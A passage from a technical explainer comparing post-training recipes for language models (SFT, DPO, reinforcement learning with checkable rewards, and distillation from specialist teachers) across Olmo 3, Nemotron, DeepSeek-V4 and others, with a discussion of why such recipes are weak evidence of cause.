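| General chat (AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO made instruction following worse, and reinforcement learning then made it better than it had been before DPO. But reinforcement learning also removed the whole gain that DPO had made on chat, even though a fifth of the reinforcement learning prompts were for chat. A later stage that rewards other things can therefore remove a gain from preference training.

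DPO was still worth running before reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1 over ten tests after SFT alone, 71.9 after SFT and reinforcement learning, and 74.1 after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. These are single runs of 1,000 steps, so small differences mean little, but the model that skipped DPO scored lower on eight of the ten tests and led by half a point or less on the other two.

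The developers dropped the KL penalty from reinforcement learning, as several other teams had done, and saw no instability. Unlike a reward model, a program that compares a final answer with the known one does not lose accuracy when the policy changes its style, though test programs for code can still have gaps. Training on a mixture of tasks partly replaced the penalty. Training on precise instructions alone raised instruction scores but lowered chat scores, while the original run, which trained on all the tasks together, kept chat scores high.

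NVIDIA's Nemotron models moved in the same direction. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the company's first attempt to scale up reinforcement learning after pretraining, with SFT first and RLHF last. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), earlier models trained on different tasks in separate stages, whereas the new ones trained on all the tasks at once. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) says that this mixture helps prevent the model from getting worse at individual tasks. Software engineering has its own stage because those attempts take so long to generate, and RLHF again comes last, to improve instruction following and the quality of interaction. Nemotron's preference stage follows the checkable tasks, whereas Olmo 3's precedes them, and neither project reports testing both orders.

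The Nemotron 3 Super recipe uses cross-entropy again at the end. The model has extra components that predict several tokens ahead, which speeds up generation. Reinforcement learning changes what the model writes, so these predictions become out of date. NVIDIA then freezes the rest of the network and trains the components by cross-entropy on the model's own responses. Cross-entropy suits this step because the components need to copy the model faithfully, though such copying is a drawback when demonstrations are uneven.

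### Merging specialists by distillation

Two recipes from 2026 add a further stage after reinforcement learning. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics, coding or instruction following. Each specialist went through SFT on data from its field and then reinforcement learning with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each sampled answer with the others for the same prompt. A single model then learned from all the specialists through on-policy distillation. It wrote its own responses and trained to reduce

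$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}})$$

on them. This is the divergence that RLHF minimises, with a trained specialist in place of the best policy $\pi^*$.

The teacher supplies much more information about alternatives than a demonstration does. Suppose the student is halfway through its own calculation and gives the correct next digit a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.60, while the teacher gives them 0.95 and 0.02. The logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's works like a reward for each token, and it is 1.15 for the correct digit and −3.40 for the wrong one. The teacher provides such a score for every possible next token at every point in the student's text. These scores are only as good as the teacher's own training, which again began with SFT.

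*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, October 2026) describes a similar stage for Super, the larger of its two models. This stage distills teacher models for video, visual tools and alignment into one model. Lightning, the smaller model, goes through one SFT stage and then RLVR, with no separate preference stage.

| Model | SFT data | Training after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 13,000 prompts with human answers | PPO with a reward model and a likelihood term on pretraining text |
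| Llama 2 (2023) | 27,540 human annotations | Rejection sampling, later with PPO |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Mostly model-written, filtered | DPO with an SFT term, in six rounds that each began with SFT |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | About 2.3 million examples with model-written reasoning | DPO, then RLVR mixed with graded chat |
| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | Not compared here | RLVR, software engineering, then RLHF |
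| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Separate data for each specialist | GRPO, then distillation into one model |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super (2026) | Two stages, which also add images to a text model | RLVR and RLHF, specialist teachers, then distillation |

All seven recipes start with SFT. The SFT term is much less common, and Llama 3 is the only model in the table whose developer describes one on chosen responses. The term was originally meant to keep a fixed set of chosen responses from becoming less likely during DPO. That reason largely disappears when reinforcement learning or distillation replaces DPO, because the model writes the responses itself.

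### Why recipes are weak evidence of cause

A recipe changes many things at once. Nemotron 3.5 Super had an extra stage of training on software projects before post-training. To measure the effect of that stage, NVIDIA applied the same experimental SFT to the model with and without it. The score on one software benchmark was 48.4% without the stage and 61.8% with it. Someone comparing two finished models could easily credit such a gain to better SFT or reinforcement learning.

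Careful ablations, in which researchers remove one part and retrain, are expensive at this scale. The Olmo 3 developers write that the cost of reinforcement learning kept them from testing all their choices of data and algorithm. One run on the 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 days before they improved their software. They tried new algorithms mainly on mathematics and, lacking compute and time, reused the smaller model's data mixture for the larger one.

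In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on Olmo 3's public data with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$, and found that the best settings changed with the size of the model and with the preference data. At 4 billion parameters, the best combination would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons, and the worst combinations left the model worse than its SFT starting point. A developer who finds that DPO beats PPO, as Meta did, may therefore only have chosen better settings for DPO.

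Their results also extend OpenAI's earlier observation about validation loss to preference training. Choosing the settings with the lowest DPO loss on held-out pairs gave results about halfway between the best and worst available, and for the smallest model those settings were the worst of all for chat. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate also depended on the test, and was one fifth as high for chat benchmarks as for tests with fixed answers.

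Agreement among recipes is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers copy one another. OLMo 2 followed Tülu 3, Meta took its SFT term from published experiments, and *Olmo 3* cites common practice as one reason for dropping the KL penalty. Developers also have more reason to describe the model they released than the attempts they abandoned.

InstructGPT is the only model in the table whose developer kept the weights private, and its recipe dates from 2022. The table therefore does not show how much SFT goes into the leading closed models of 2026, or whether any of them is still trained with an SFT term in its preference loss.
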